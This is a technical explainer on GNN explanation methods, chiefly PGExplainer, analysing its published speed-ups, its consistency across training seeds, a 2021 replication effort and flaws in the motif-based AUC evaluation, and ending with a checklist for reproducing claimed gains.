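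## Measuring the speed and the consistency gained

A shared explainer that passes these checks must still be worth the effort of training, which it can be if it is faster than a separate search for each input or gives more consistent explanations. Published figures support both advantages, but the figures depend heavily on what one counts.

### What "108 times faster" compares

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer is up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. They timed only inference for PGExplainer, where a trained explainer explains one new input, but timed the whole optimization for GNNExplainer.

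A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Luo and colleagues objected that it left out PGExplainer's total training time. The reason given in the paper's supplement is that PGExplainer performs relatively well after training on only a few instances. This suggests that training can be short, but someone with ten molecules to explain still has to wait for it. In the 2024 journal version, Luo and colleagues added a row labeled "w/ Training". They don't define it, but total training time is the most natural reading, and the last column below assumes it:

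| Dataset | GNNExplainer, per input | PGExplainer, per input | Speed-up | "w/ Training" | Inputs needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 651 ms | 10.9 ms | 59 | 4.6 s | 8 |
| BA-Community | 697 ms | 24.1 ms | 29 | 25.4 s | 38 |
| Tree-Cycles | 690 ms | 6.4 ms | 108 | 6.1 s | 9 |
| Tree-Grid | 713 ms | 6.7 ms | 106 | 18.5 s | 27 |
| BA-2motifs | 935 ms | 80.1 ms | 12 | 9.9 s | 12 |
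| MUTAG | 410 ms | 9.7 ms | 42 | 42.6 s | 107 |

These are the developers' own measurements on a single graphics card, and the speed-up depends on the GNN. When they switched to a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, the speed-up fell from 42 to 6 on MUTAG but stayed at 103 on Tree-Cycles. The speed-up also depends on how many optimization steps the user chooses to run in GNNExplainer. Halving the steps would reduce the speed-up of 108 to about 54.

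Running time depends little on the number of edges at this scale. PGExplainer took eight times as long for a BA-2motifs graph as for a molecule, although the molecules have more edges on average (62 against 51). Fixed software overhead probably dominates, so the ratios may not carry over to another implementation.

### How many inputs repay the training

Training breaks even after $n^* = C/(p - q)$ inputs, the training time $C$ divided by the time saved per input. In an invented example, training takes 300 s, GNNExplainer takes $p = 2$ s per molecule and the trained explainer takes $q = 0.02$ s. Then $n^* = 300/1.98 \approx 151.5$, so training saves time from the 152nd molecule on.

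The published timings give much lower thresholds, between 8 and 107 inputs. The MUTAG threshold is probably too low for someone who trains on the whole dataset. Thirty epochs over all 4,337 molecules, at 9.7 ms each, would take 21 minutes plus the time for backpropagation, rather than 42.6 s. The published run must have used a subset or processed many molecules at once. Without either shortcut, the threshold would exceed 3,100 molecules.

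$C$ should also include every training run needed to get a usable explainer. If the user in the invented example tries 20 combinations of penalty weights, $C$ grows to 6,000 s and the threshold rises to 3,031 molecules. GNNExplainer has penalty weights too, but they can be tuned on a small sample. Trying 20 settings on ten molecules would take 400 s, which lowers the threshold only to 2,829.

If the GNN changes every week, a team that explains 100 molecules a week never breaks even, because training takes 300 s and saves only 198 s on explanations. Checking the amortization gap on a hundred graphs would take another 200 s for each version. Training may still be worthwhile if a chemist browses molecules interactively and wants each explanation immediately, because the break-even point is based on total time, not waiting time.

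For GraphMask, Schlichtkrull and colleagues give only the limit mentioned before, that each training iteration takes at most twice as long as an ordinary training iteration of the GNN. The extra time comes from the first of GraphMask's two forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the extra pass adds only about a third to the ordinary iteration time, plus the time for the gate network. If an ordinary iteration takes 10 s and GraphMask needs 100 iterations, training takes at most 2,000 s. The number of iterations is hard to know in advance, so the limit alone doesn't give a break-even point.

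### Three meanings of consistency

Papers use "consistent" for at least three properties of an explainer:

- **Same rule:** it scores edges in every input by the same function.
- **Same mask across seeds:** training it again with different random numbers gives the same masks.
- **Same mask on re-explanation:** applying it to its own explanation returns that explanation.

A shared network has the first property by design, so no experiment is needed to show it. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested that a shared network may also fill in motif edges that a search on one input misses when a smaller piece of the motif is enough for that input. The other two properties don't follow from sharing a network, so they have to be measured.

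### Agreement between seeds

To test whether GraphMask's choices depend on the random seed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained it with five seeds and compared the gates using Fleiss' kappa. This statistic corrects the agreement between several raters, here the five runs, for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of runs that make the same decision about a gate, averaged over all gates. $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected if each run opened the same proportion of gates at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

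The correction matters because most gates are closed. In the role labeler with a BiLSTM, GraphMask keeps only 4% of the messages, so two random masks of that size would agree on 92% of the gates. The last two columns of this table follow from kappa and the share of open gates, if every seed opens about the same share:

| Model | Open gates | Kappa | Gates on which two runs agree | Retained messages that a second run also retains |
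|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 27% | 0.65 | 86% | 74% |
| Roles, BiLSTM and GNN | 4% | 0.79 | 98% | 80% |
| Roles, GNN only | 16% | 0.74 | 93% | 78% |

The GraphMask paper calls the agreement between seeds on question answering high, but about a quarter of the retained edges would change with another seed. In the earlier test, deleting a random quarter of the retained edges lowered the model's accuracy by 3.4 points. If the other seeds' masks preserve accuracy equally well, the edges they add must make up for those they drop. In that case, the model has several nearly equivalent sets of edges, and a single mask shows only one of them. These figures cover only amortized GraphMask, so they don't show how much of the agreement comes from amortization.

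*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compares a shared explainer with a per-instance one, using five runs of each. Its measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts how many of the highest-scoring edges differ between runs:

| Explainer | Tree-Grid, top 2 | Tree-Grid, top 4 | Tree-Grid, top 6 | MUTAG, top 1 | MUTAG, top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 1.85 | 3.14 | 4.39 | 1.12 | 4.78 |
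| PGExplainer | 1.23 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 3.42 |

A distance of 1.12 for a single edge is possible only if a replacement counts more than once, presumably as one edge lost and one gained. If so, a new run on Tree-Grid replaces 2.2 of GNNExplainer's top six edges but only 0.7 of PGExplainer's. On MUTAG, it replaces 2.4 and 1.7, so PGExplainer's advantage is much smaller on real molecules. Some of the remaining differences may be harmless swaps between nearly tied edges, such as the two N–O bonds of a nitro group. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer's distance is lower for the top four edges than for the top two, so the runs choose nearly the same four edges but rank them differently.

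*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) gives the same baseline figures for Tree-Grid, so it probably isn't an independent replication. Both papers add a loss that keeps the GNN's internal vectors on the masked graph close to the original ones. In the 2022 experiments, the added loss lowered PGExplainer's distance for the top six edges on MUTAG from 3.42 to 1.86.

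PGExplainer's accuracy, however, does not seem consistent between runs on every dataset. Luo and colleagues ran it ten times on each dataset and measured the AUC, which shows how well its edge scores rank motif edges above the others (0.5 is random and 1 is perfect). The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.007 on Tree-Cycles to 0.021 on BA-2motifs. On MUTAG with a GCN it was 0.084, compared with 0.002 for GNNExplainer.

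GNNExplainer can have a steadier AUC than PGExplainer even when its masks are less stable, because the AUC summarizes many molecules. GNNExplainer's errors are largely separate for each molecule, so they mostly cancel out. PGExplainer uses one network for all molecules, so a poor training run can affect them all in the same direction. Suppose the AUC for a single molecule has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. The average over 100 molecules then has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the errors are independent, but 0.1 if they are identical.

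Amortization therefore replaces many small risks with one large one, so it is sensible to train several explainers before relying on any of them. Three runs are too few to measure how much the results vary. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026), which reran a tree-search explainer with three seeds on 20 graphs per dataset, warns that the resulting standard deviation is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For normally distributed results, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Ten runs also take ten times the training time, which raises the break-even point in the invented example to 1,516 molecules.

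### More training instances, less spread

Luo and colleagues also trained PGExplainer on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 instances and tested it on other instances. With more training instances, the AUC increased and its standard deviation fell. They conclude that PGExplainer does relatively well with few instances, and they give this as a reason for leaving out the training time.

This conclusion may not hold for molecules, because all five datasets in the experiment are synthetic. Every instance in BA-Shapes contains the same house-shaped motif, so a few examples cover nearly everything the explainer has to learn. Mutagenic molecules may contain NH2, NO2 or something else, and training an explainer on five nitro compounds gives it no examples of amines.

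The experiment also used more data than the number of training instances suggests, because half of the remaining instances served as a validation set for tuning the settings. BA-2motifs has 1,000 graphs, so with five training graphs, the validation set contained almost 500. If the tuning used the AUC, it also required knowing the correct motif in each of these graphs, which is rarely possible for real molecules.

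Luo and colleagues compared different amounts of random noise in training with a deterministic version and found that the noise consistently improved the results on MUTAG. Removing it to reduce the spread may therefore make the explanations worse. Averaging the scores of several trained explainers is probably a safer way to get stable masks, although it multiplies the computation.

### Explaining an explanation

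Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study what happens when an explainer receives its own explanation as input. If $e$ is the explainer and $G$ the graph, they compare two masks:

$$M^{(1)} = e(G), \qquad M^{(2)} = e\big(G \odot M^{(1)}\big)$$

They tested four GNNs with built-in explainers, which first choose a subgraph and then predict from it. The two masks differed in all four. On BA-2motifs, the scores of edges inside the planted motif were mostly stable, but the scores of some other edges changed considerably.

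The direct cause is message passing. The first mask weakens some messages, which changes the node vectors that the explainer uses to compute its scores. Tai and colleagues propose that motif edges are stable because training attaches a fixed signal to the edges the model needs, while other edges get scores that depend on their surroundings. When they increased the size penalty in one model, the motif edges' scores also began to vary with their surroundings, and the model's accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but the fixed signals are still an assumption.

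Their remedy lowers the score of each edge in proportion to its instability:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\Big(0,\; \big(1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|\big)\, m^{(1)}\Big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4. An edge that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks above it. This adjustment improved the AUC in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added 4–6% more computation, compared with about 400% for an ensemble of five independently trained models. Faithfulness did not always improve. For one model on mutagenicity data, a measure of how much the explanation changes the prediction rose from 0.37% to 1.22% (lower is better).

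The same cause should apply to PGExplainer, which also computes its scores from the GNN's vectors. In nitrobenzene, the ring bond between C1 and C2 may get a high score partly because both carbons' vectors contain information about the nitro group. If the first mask weakens the bond between C1 and the nitrogen, less of that information reaches the ring, and the ring bond's score may fall.

GraphMask should be partly immune. Closing other gates can't change its layer 1 gates, which depend only on the atoms' starting vectors and the messages between them, but it can change the gates at higher layers, because their inputs have passed through the masked layers below.

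It is less clear whether unstable edges are unimportant when the explainer is trained after the classifier. A built-in explainer trains together with the classifier, so the classifier learns to work with masked graphs. A frozen GNN has usually seen only complete molecules, so a heavily masked one is out of distribution. The second mask may then change because the GNN's output on the masked molecule is unreliable, even if the first mask was right. Re-explanation takes little compute and can point to edges worth checking, but lowering their scores automatically would need separate validation for PGExplainer or GraphMask.

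### Consistently wrong

In the star-graph task, PGExplainer as published gives every edge the same score. It applies the same rule to every star, every seed produces the same tie, and re-explaining a star doesn't break the tie. The explainer is perfectly consistent in all three senses, but its masks contain no information about which colors matter.

Erasure search fails differently. If it receives its own one-edge explanation as input, it returns the same edge, so the explanation is stable even though it omits six of the seven edges that matter. Running the search with different seeds could expose the problem here, because it may pick a different red edge each time.

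A score can be steady even when the masks are no better than random. With a GCN on BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.498 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Ranking the edges at random would give almost the same result, an average of 0.5 with a spread of about 0.004 over 1,000 graphs of this size. The small spread is therefore not evidence that the individual masks agree.

Disagreement between seeds is a good reason to distrust a mask, but agreement isn't evidence for the mask until it has been compared with a baseline. One possible baseline is agreement with the explainer retrained on a randomized GNN, described in the previous section. Suppose five explainers for the real GNN agree with each other with a kappa of 0.75, and with the explainer for the random GNN with a kappa of 0.70. Most of the consistency would then come from the molecules and the training method, not from what the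 GNN has learned about mutagens.

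## Reproducing PGExplainer's published results

Luo and colleagues claimed that PGExplainer was faster and more accurate than earlier explainers. They reported relative gains in AUC of up to 13.0% on node tasks and 24.7% on graph tasks. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer praised their "really strong empirical results" and asked them to ensure that others could reproduce the work. Four researchers tried in 2021 and found that they could not do so from the paper alone.

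### Six datasets and one score

Five of the six datasets are synthetic. They are built by attaching small motifs to a base graph, and the motifs determine the labels. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph in which a few nodes have many edges. A "house" is a square with a triangle on top.

| Dataset | Base | Motif | What the GNN predicts | GNN test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
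| BA-Shapes | BA graph with 300 nodes | house | a node's position in a house, or none | 0.97 |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs with node features | house | position and community | 0.93 |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | six-node cycle | whether a node is in a cycle | 0.99 |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 3-by-3 grid | whether a node is in a grid | 0.94 |
| BA-2motifs | many small BA graphs | house or five-node cycle | which motif the graph contains | 1.00 |
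| MUTAG | carbon rings | NH2 and NO2 | whether a molecule is mutagenic | 0.87 |

Luo and colleagues treat explanation as a classification of edges. Motif edges are positive, all others are negative, and the explainer's edge values serve as scores. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, with a tie counting as half. Suppose an explainer ranks the nine bonds of nitrobenzene like this:

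| Rank | Bond | In the NO2 group? | Bonds outside the group that rank lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N–O | yes | 7 |
| 2 | C1–N | no | |
| 3 | N–O | yes | 6 |
| 4 to 9 | ring bonds | no | |

The motif bond ranks higher in 13 of the 14 pairs of one motif bond and one other bond, so the AUC is 0.93. The same ranking would have an AUC of 1 if we counted C1–N, the link to the ring, as part of the motif, so the result depends on a decision about chemistry that is unrelated to the explainer.

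The AUC also depends on how we combine the graphs. Suppose an explainer gives the two motif bonds in one nitrobenzene-like molecule a score of 0.9 and the other seven 0.6, and in a second such molecule gives the motif bonds 0.5 and the others 0.1. The AUC for each molecule is 1. If we pool the bonds of both molecules before ranking them, the second molecule's motif bonds rank below the first's non-motif bonds, and the AUC drops to 0.75.

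Luo and colleagues don't specify which of these they did, but on node tasks they probably pooled. A three-layer GNN uses only the edges within three steps of a node. For the node opposite the point where a six-node cycle joins the tree, those are just the cycle's own edges, unless a random edge is nearby. None of them are negative, so this node has no AUC of its own. Its neighbors in the cycle each have one negative edge, so each of their AUCs would be based on only six comparisons.

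### What the gains amount to

These are the AUC scores that Luo and colleagues published, with the standard deviation over ten runs for PGExplainer:

| Dataset | GRAD | ATT | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | – | 0.925 | 0.963 ± 0.011 | 4.1% |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | – | 0.836 | 0.945 ± 0.019 | 13.0% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | – | 0.948 | 0.987 ± 0.007 | 4.1% |
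| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | – | 0.875 | 0.907 ± 0.014 | 3.7% |
| BA-2motifs | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.926 ± 0.021 | 24.7% |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.653 | 0.727 | 0.873 ± 0.013 | 11.5% |

GRAD scores an edge by how strongly the GNN's loss responds to it. Gradient scores nodes in a similar way, then gives each edge the average score of its two nodes. ATT trains a separate GNN with attention, which weights each neighbor, and uses the average attention weight as the edge's score.

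The abstract describes the 24.7% as a gain "over the leading baseline", but it is the gain over GNNExplainer, and the leading baseline on BA-2motifs was Gradient. Against Gradient's 0.773, the gain is 19.8%. On MUTAG, the published 11.5% is the gain over the best competitor, GRAD, and the gain over GNNExplainer would have been 20.1%. The last column therefore mixes two rules for choosing the baseline. PGExplainer comes first under either rule, but its largest gain on a graph task is 19.8% if we always use the best baseline and about 25% if we always use GNNExplainer.

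Percentage gains in AUC are also hard to compare, because random scores already give 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order (1 − AUC) is more informative. On Tree-Cycles, this share falls from 5.2% with GNNExplainer to 1.3% with PGExplainer, a reduction of three quarters. On BA-2motifs, it falls from 25.8% to 7.4%, a reduction of slightly less than three quarters. The published AUC gains are 4.1% on Tree-Cycles and 24.7% on BA-2motifs.

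The smaller gains need several runs to confirm. On Tree-Grid, PGExplainer leads by 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.014, so a single run one standard deviation below the mean would show only about half the published gain. The lead over GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs is almost nine standard deviations, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain a failure to reproduce it. But Luo and colleagues report no standard deviations for the baselines and don't state whether the ten runs also retrained the GNN. If the runs retrained only the explainer, the true spread could be larger.

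### The 2021 replication

Lars Holdijk, Maarten Boon, Stijn Henckens and Lysander de Jong published their replication, *Re: Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, in ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research. They could not reproduce the published results from the paper alone, but they recovered some of them using the original code. PGExplainer still did better than GNNExplainer, though they had doubts about whether the evaluation measures what it should.

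This is stronger evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for the size of the gain. It also means that the paper alone doesn't define the method that produced the numbers, which matters to anyone reimplementing it from the equations.

One cause was that the paper and the code used different settings. The paper's supplement gives one list of settings for all six datasets, but some AUC scores in the experiment with few training instances were higher than in the main results, which Luo and colleagues attribute to tuning the settings on validation data. A replicator could therefore exceed the published figures by tuning PGExplainer, or fall well short by using the wrong settings, and either result would be weak evidence about the method.

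The evaluation code was also missing, so the replicators had to decide which nodes or graphs to explain, which edges to count as motif edges, and how to combine the scores. The nitrobenzene examples show that one such decision can change an AUC by 0.07 or 0.25, and most of the published gains are smaller than 0.25.

Luo and colleagues advised the replicators to follow the code where it disagreed with the paper, and did not share the concerns about the evaluation. In their README, which survives in a copy of the repository, Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, they thank the groups that reimplemented the method and list the replication first, but note that it used "different GCN models" from the original implementation.

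An explainer's score depends on the GNN it explains, so a test on a different GCN is a poor check of the published figures. But the 2020 paper presents PGExplainer as an explainer for any GNN-based model, and the test is a good check of that broader claim. PGExplainer still outperformed GNNExplainer in that test.

The README also lists a second reproduction report and the version in the DIG library. The number of implementations is a poor guide to the number of independent confirmations, since groups often build on each other's code. For example, Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini started from the replicators' repository to develop a way of training GNNs that are easier to explain (*A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*). Any questionable choice in the replicators' evaluation could carry over into work like this, and the two sets of results would then agree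 because they share that choice.

### A GNN that keeps changing its mind

The replicators also found that the code left batch normalization in training mode during evaluation. Batch normalization is a layer that shifts and rescales each entry of the node vectors to a standard range:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $x$ is the old value, $\mu$ and $s^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the layer computes $\mu$ and $s^2$ from the nodes in the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed values accumulated during training. A frozen GNN should be in evaluation mode. Otherwise its output for one node depends on all the others in the batch, so the function it computes changes even though its weights are fixed.

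Suppose a small molecule has four atoms, and one entry of their vectors is 7 for the nitrogen and 3 for each of the others. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.73. Let these also be the stored values, set $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and ignore $\varepsilon$. Suppose the GNN predicts "mutagenic" if the nitrogen's normalized value is above 1. We now weaken an edge, which lowers the nitrogen's value from 7 to 5, or leave the molecule intact and add a second one to the batch whose four atoms all have the value 7:

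| Situation | Nitrogen, training mode | Nitrogen, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule alone, no mask | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Molecule alone, edge weakened | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| No mask, second molecule in the batch | 0.77 | 1.73 |

In evaluation mode, weakening the edge changes the prediction to "harmless", so the edge matters. In training mode, the mask has no effect, because it lowers the mean and the standard deviation along with the nitrogen's value, and the normalization cancels the change exactly. An explainer trained on this feedback learns that it can remove the edge without changing the prediction, and the size penalty then favors removing it. In the last row, the prediction changes although the molecule is unchanged.

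Training mode can also cause the opposite error. If a mask changes one of the other atoms from 3 to 0, the nitrogen's normalized value falls from 1.73 to 1.51, even if no message connects the two atoms. The explainer would then assign some importance to an edge that has no influence on the nitrogen in the properly frozen GNN.

The fault can affect the AUC in two ways, even though computing the AUC doesn't require running the GNN on a masked graph. Both PGExplainer and GNNExplainer train with a loss that compares predictions on masked and unmasked graphs, and PGExplainer also takes the GNN's node vectors as input. Finding out whether the fault favors one explainer requires an experiment that runs both in both modes.

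The supplement's description of the GNN makes the fault harder to notice because it omits batch normalization, listing only three GNN layers, a max-pooling layer for graph tasks and a final classifier. Someone who builds the GNN from this description unknowingly avoids the fault but ends up with a different GNN from the one in the code. Following the code, as Luo and colleagues advised, may reproduce the fault along with the numbers.

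Setting a model to evaluation mode doesn't always stop its output from depending on the rest of the batch. In a PyTorch forum post, *Model.eval() not causing GraphNorm to use running stats*, a user reports that a model's output still changed with batch size in evaluation mode because its GraphNorm layer kept using statistics from the current batch. The post isn't about PGExplainer, but it is a reason to test a model by running one graph alone and then with others.

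### Numbers in the paper that don't match

Some discrepancies are visible without running any code. Luo and colleagues describe BA-2motifs as a dataset of 800 graphs in their text, but their table of statistics gives 1,000. The table is probably right, because it also lists 25,000 nodes, which is exactly 25 per graph for 1,000 graphs but 31.25 for 800.

Tree-Cycles has a similar problem. The text describes 80 six-node cycles attached to a balanced binary tree with 8 levels. A tree with eight levels below its root has 511 nodes, so the total should be 991, but the table gives 871, which fits 60 cycles. The tree is not the source of the error, because the same tree with 80 nine-node grids has 1,231 nodes, which matches the table's figure for Tree-Grid.

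The main text and the supplement are also inconsistent about the attention baseline, ATT. According to the main text, ATT needs its own GNN because the attention weights are trained together with the model. In the supplement, all methods, including ATT, share one GNN. If the main text is right, ATT's low AUC partly reflects a difference in the model, not only in the explanation method.

None of these slips is likely to explain much of a gap in AUC, but they make it safer to use the released data files than to regenerate the datasets from the description.

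### When the motif isn't the right answer

The replicators' doubts about the evaluation are part of a wider debate. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected that a GNN can predict correctly without using the whole motif. An explainer that faithfully reports only the part the GNN uses will then lose points for omitting the rest.

In BA-2motifs, for example, a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge between the square and the triangle. Deleting this edge turns a house into the motif of the other class, so in principle a GNN could separate the classes by the effects of this edge alone. Suppose it does, and an explainer gives this edge the highest score and all other edges the same low score. The benchmark's ground truth is all six edges of the house. One of them scores higher than every edge in the base graph and the other five tie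 with those edges, so the AUC is $(1 + 5 \times 0.5)/6 = 0.58$, barely better than chance, even though the mask identifies the decisive edge exactly. When the GNN predicts "cycle", the evidence may be that the extra edge is absent, which no ranking of existing edges can express.

The same happens when a molecule contains more evidence than the GNN needs. For example, a benzene ring may have two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction. A mask that selects the two N–O bonds of one group and gives the other ten bonds equal scores preserves the prediction, but its AUC is only 0.75, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

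Edges outside the motif can also be relevant. In BA-Community, the GNN has to predict which of two communities a node belongs to, and the communities differ in their node features. Each node's features are noisy, so a GNN could reasonably average over many neighbors, including those in the base graph, but the benchmark counts every base edge as wrong.

Luo and colleagues have a reasonable case for their approach on the simpler datasets. The motif determines the label, so a GNN with an accuracy of 1.00 on BA-2motifs must have learned something about it, and an explainer that ranks random base edges at the top has probably failed. But the AUC doesn't distinguish an explainer that highlights base edges from one that highlights only part of the motif. Measuring the share of the top one, two or three edges that belong to the motif can separate them. The one-edge mask for the house would score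 perfectly on its first edge. An explainer with the same AUC that chose at random would score about one in four, since six of a graph's roughly 26 edges form the house.

The ground truth for MUTAG is harder to defend. Luo and colleagues point out that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and nonmutagenic molecules, so they count the rings as background and only NH2 and NO2 as motifs. Rings alone can't separate the classes, but the chemistry the paper cites concerns carbon rings *with* these groups. If the GNN reacts to a nitro group only when it is attached to a ring, the ring is part of the reason for the prediction. In the paper's example, GNNExplainer highlights the carbon rings and part of a nitro group. Luo and colleagues count this as a mistake, but only a test on the GNN could show whether it was one.

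The MUTAG score also covers only mutagens that contain NH2 or NO2, since no other molecules have an agreed motif. A method can therefore get a nearly perfect score without any knowledge of the GNN, for instance by ranking every N–O and N–H bond first. The evaluation would never penalize this rule for highlighting the same bonds in a molecule that the GNN classifies as harmless. And since the GNN misclassifies roughly one test molecule in eight, it probably classifies some of the mutagens as harmless. Unless the evaluation leaves these out, it rewards explanations that attribute a "harmless" prediction to a toxic group.

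### Does the score favor a shared explainer?

If Luo and colleagues pooled the edges of all inputs, the comparison may favor PGExplainer, because the AUC then depends partly on whether scores are comparable from one input to the next. PGExplainer's scores usually are, since it computes them all with one function. GNNExplainer optimizes each mask separately, so one mask may end with values around 0.9 and the next with values around 0.5. It could rank the edges within every graph perfectly and still get an AUC of 0.75, as in the example of the two molecules, even though a chemist who looks at one molecule at a time wouldn't notice the difference in scale.

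The other reason is that the motif is the most regular part of the data. Every house looks alike, while the base graphs are random, so nodes in the same position of different houses have similar final vectors. The easiest rule for a shared network to learn is to give high scores to all edges between such nodes. GNNExplainer's objective doesn't favor the whole house if half of it preserves the prediction. This may be an advantage for PGExplainer, as in the star-graph task, where the shared explainer correctly kept more edges than the smallest sufficient set. But if the GNN relies only on the extra edge, the shared network marks too many edges and gets a higher evaluation score as a result.

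One could find out which it is by testing PGExplainer on a GNN that is known to ignore the motif's edges. One way to get such a GNN is to give every node in a house a distinctive feature, train on these graphs, and confirm that the predictions stay the same when all the house edges are removed. A faithful edge explainer should have no preference for these edges, so its AUC should be near 0.5. If PGExplainer still scored 0.9, a high AUC on the original benchmark would be weak evidence that its explanations describe the GNN.

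Until someone runs such a test, the most cautious reading of the published results is that PGExplainer recovers planted motifs better than GNNExplainer under the 2020 evaluation, and that a replication found a difference in the same direction. These results don't establish how much of the difference reflects greater faithfulness.

### A checklist for reproducing a claimed gain

These steps apply to PGExplainer and to most later explainers that report a higher AUC.

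1. Recompute the percentage from the published scores and note which baseline it uses. For PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, this takes a minute and changes 24.7% to 19.8% if the comparison is with the best one.
2. Run the original code unchanged before writing a new version, with the software it was made for. Lustrewilkin lists Python 3.6.8 and TensorFlow 2.0. Print the settings that the program actually uses and compare them with the paper.
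3. Count the graphs, nodes and motifs in the data files.
4. Train one GNN, save its weights and use the same file for every explainer. Check its accuracy against the published figure. If the paper and the code describe different GNNs, test both.
5. Run one graph through the GNN alone, then in a small batch and in a large one. The predictions should agree up to rounding error. If they don't, look for a normalization layer in training mode, repair it and report the results with and without the repair.
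6. Give the baseline the same number of tuning attempts as the new method. Don't choose settings by their AUC on motifs, because that uses the answers the explainer is supposed to find.
7. Decide before seeing any results which inputs to explain, which edges count as the motif and what to do with wrong predictions. Compute the AUC both per graph and pooled. If the gain appears only in the pooled version, it comes from the scale of the scores.
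8. Include a random ranking and a simple rule that ignores the GNN, such as the distance from the node being explained or, for MUTAG, the N–O and N–H rule. A gain over GNNExplainer means little if the simple rule does as well.
9. Repeat the experiment with at least ten seeds for every method that uses randomness, and with several separately trained GNNs. Report the spread for the baselines too.
10. If the result differs from the published one, change one thing at a time, starting from the original code. Switching the GNN, the penalty weights and the evaluation all at once makes it impossible to tell which of them caused the difference.
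11. Run the deletion tests described earlier on the masks of both methods. If the method with the higher AUC does no better here, the gain is in finding motifs and not in explaining the model.

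## Comparing explainers on later benchmarks and on molecules

Several research groups have since used PGExplainer as a baseline for their own methods. The scores they report for it on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, the two graph-classification datasets in the 2020 paper, range from nearly perfect to not much better than chance.

### PGExplainer's score in three papers

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) introduced GSAT, a GNN with a built-in explainer, and compared it with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask. Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, adapted PGExplainer to GNNs that process a graph as a collection of subgraphs, and ran the original version for comparison. Both papers used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbors' vectors and passes the sum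 through a small MLP. The scores are AUCs against the planted motifs or, on MUTAG, the NH2 and NO2 groups:

| Source | GNN | Runs | BA-2motifs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | three-layer GNN | 10 | 0.926 ± 0.021 | 0.873 ± 0.013 |
| GSAT paper | GIN | 10, each with a newly trained GNN | 0.846 ± 0.091 | 0.609 ± 0.171 |
| Guerra and colleagues | GIN | not stated | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.63 ± 0.18 |

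On BA-2motifs, one of the later scores is below the original and the other is above it. On MUTAG, both are about 0.25 lower, and the spread is 13 times as large. Guerra and colleagues note that their results differ from the published ones, but they used the original implementation with the same settings, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain their low MUTAG score. PGExplainer didn't fail on BA-2motifs, so it isn't generally unsuited to a GIN either. Luo and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets, and Guerra and colleagues kept them, so nobody tuned the explainer for molecules.

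Readers should also check which dataset a paper means by "MUTAG", because two share the name. One is an older collection of 188 nitro compounds. The other is the set of 4,337 molecules that Luo and colleagues use and Guerra and colleagues call Mutagenicity. The GSAT paper cites the older collection but takes its motif labels from Luo and colleagues, so it probably uses the larger set.

### How much depends on the GNN

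The GSAT paper attributes the lower scores it reports to the choice of GNN: "we do not cherry pick the pre-trained model." Each of its ten runs used a newly trained GIN. Luo and colleagues probably reused one GNN per dataset, in which case their ± 0.013 does not include variation between GNNs.

A rough calculation shows how large this variation could be. If AUCs are normally distributed, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The third column applies this to the GSAT paper's results:

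| Explainer and dataset | Mean of ten GNNs | Expected best of ten | Published in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer, BA-2motifs | 0.846 | 0.986 | 0.926 |
| PGExplainer, MUTAG | 0.609 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| GNNExplainer, BA-2motifs | 0.674 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| GNNExplainer, MUTAG | 0.620 | 0.704 | 0.727 |

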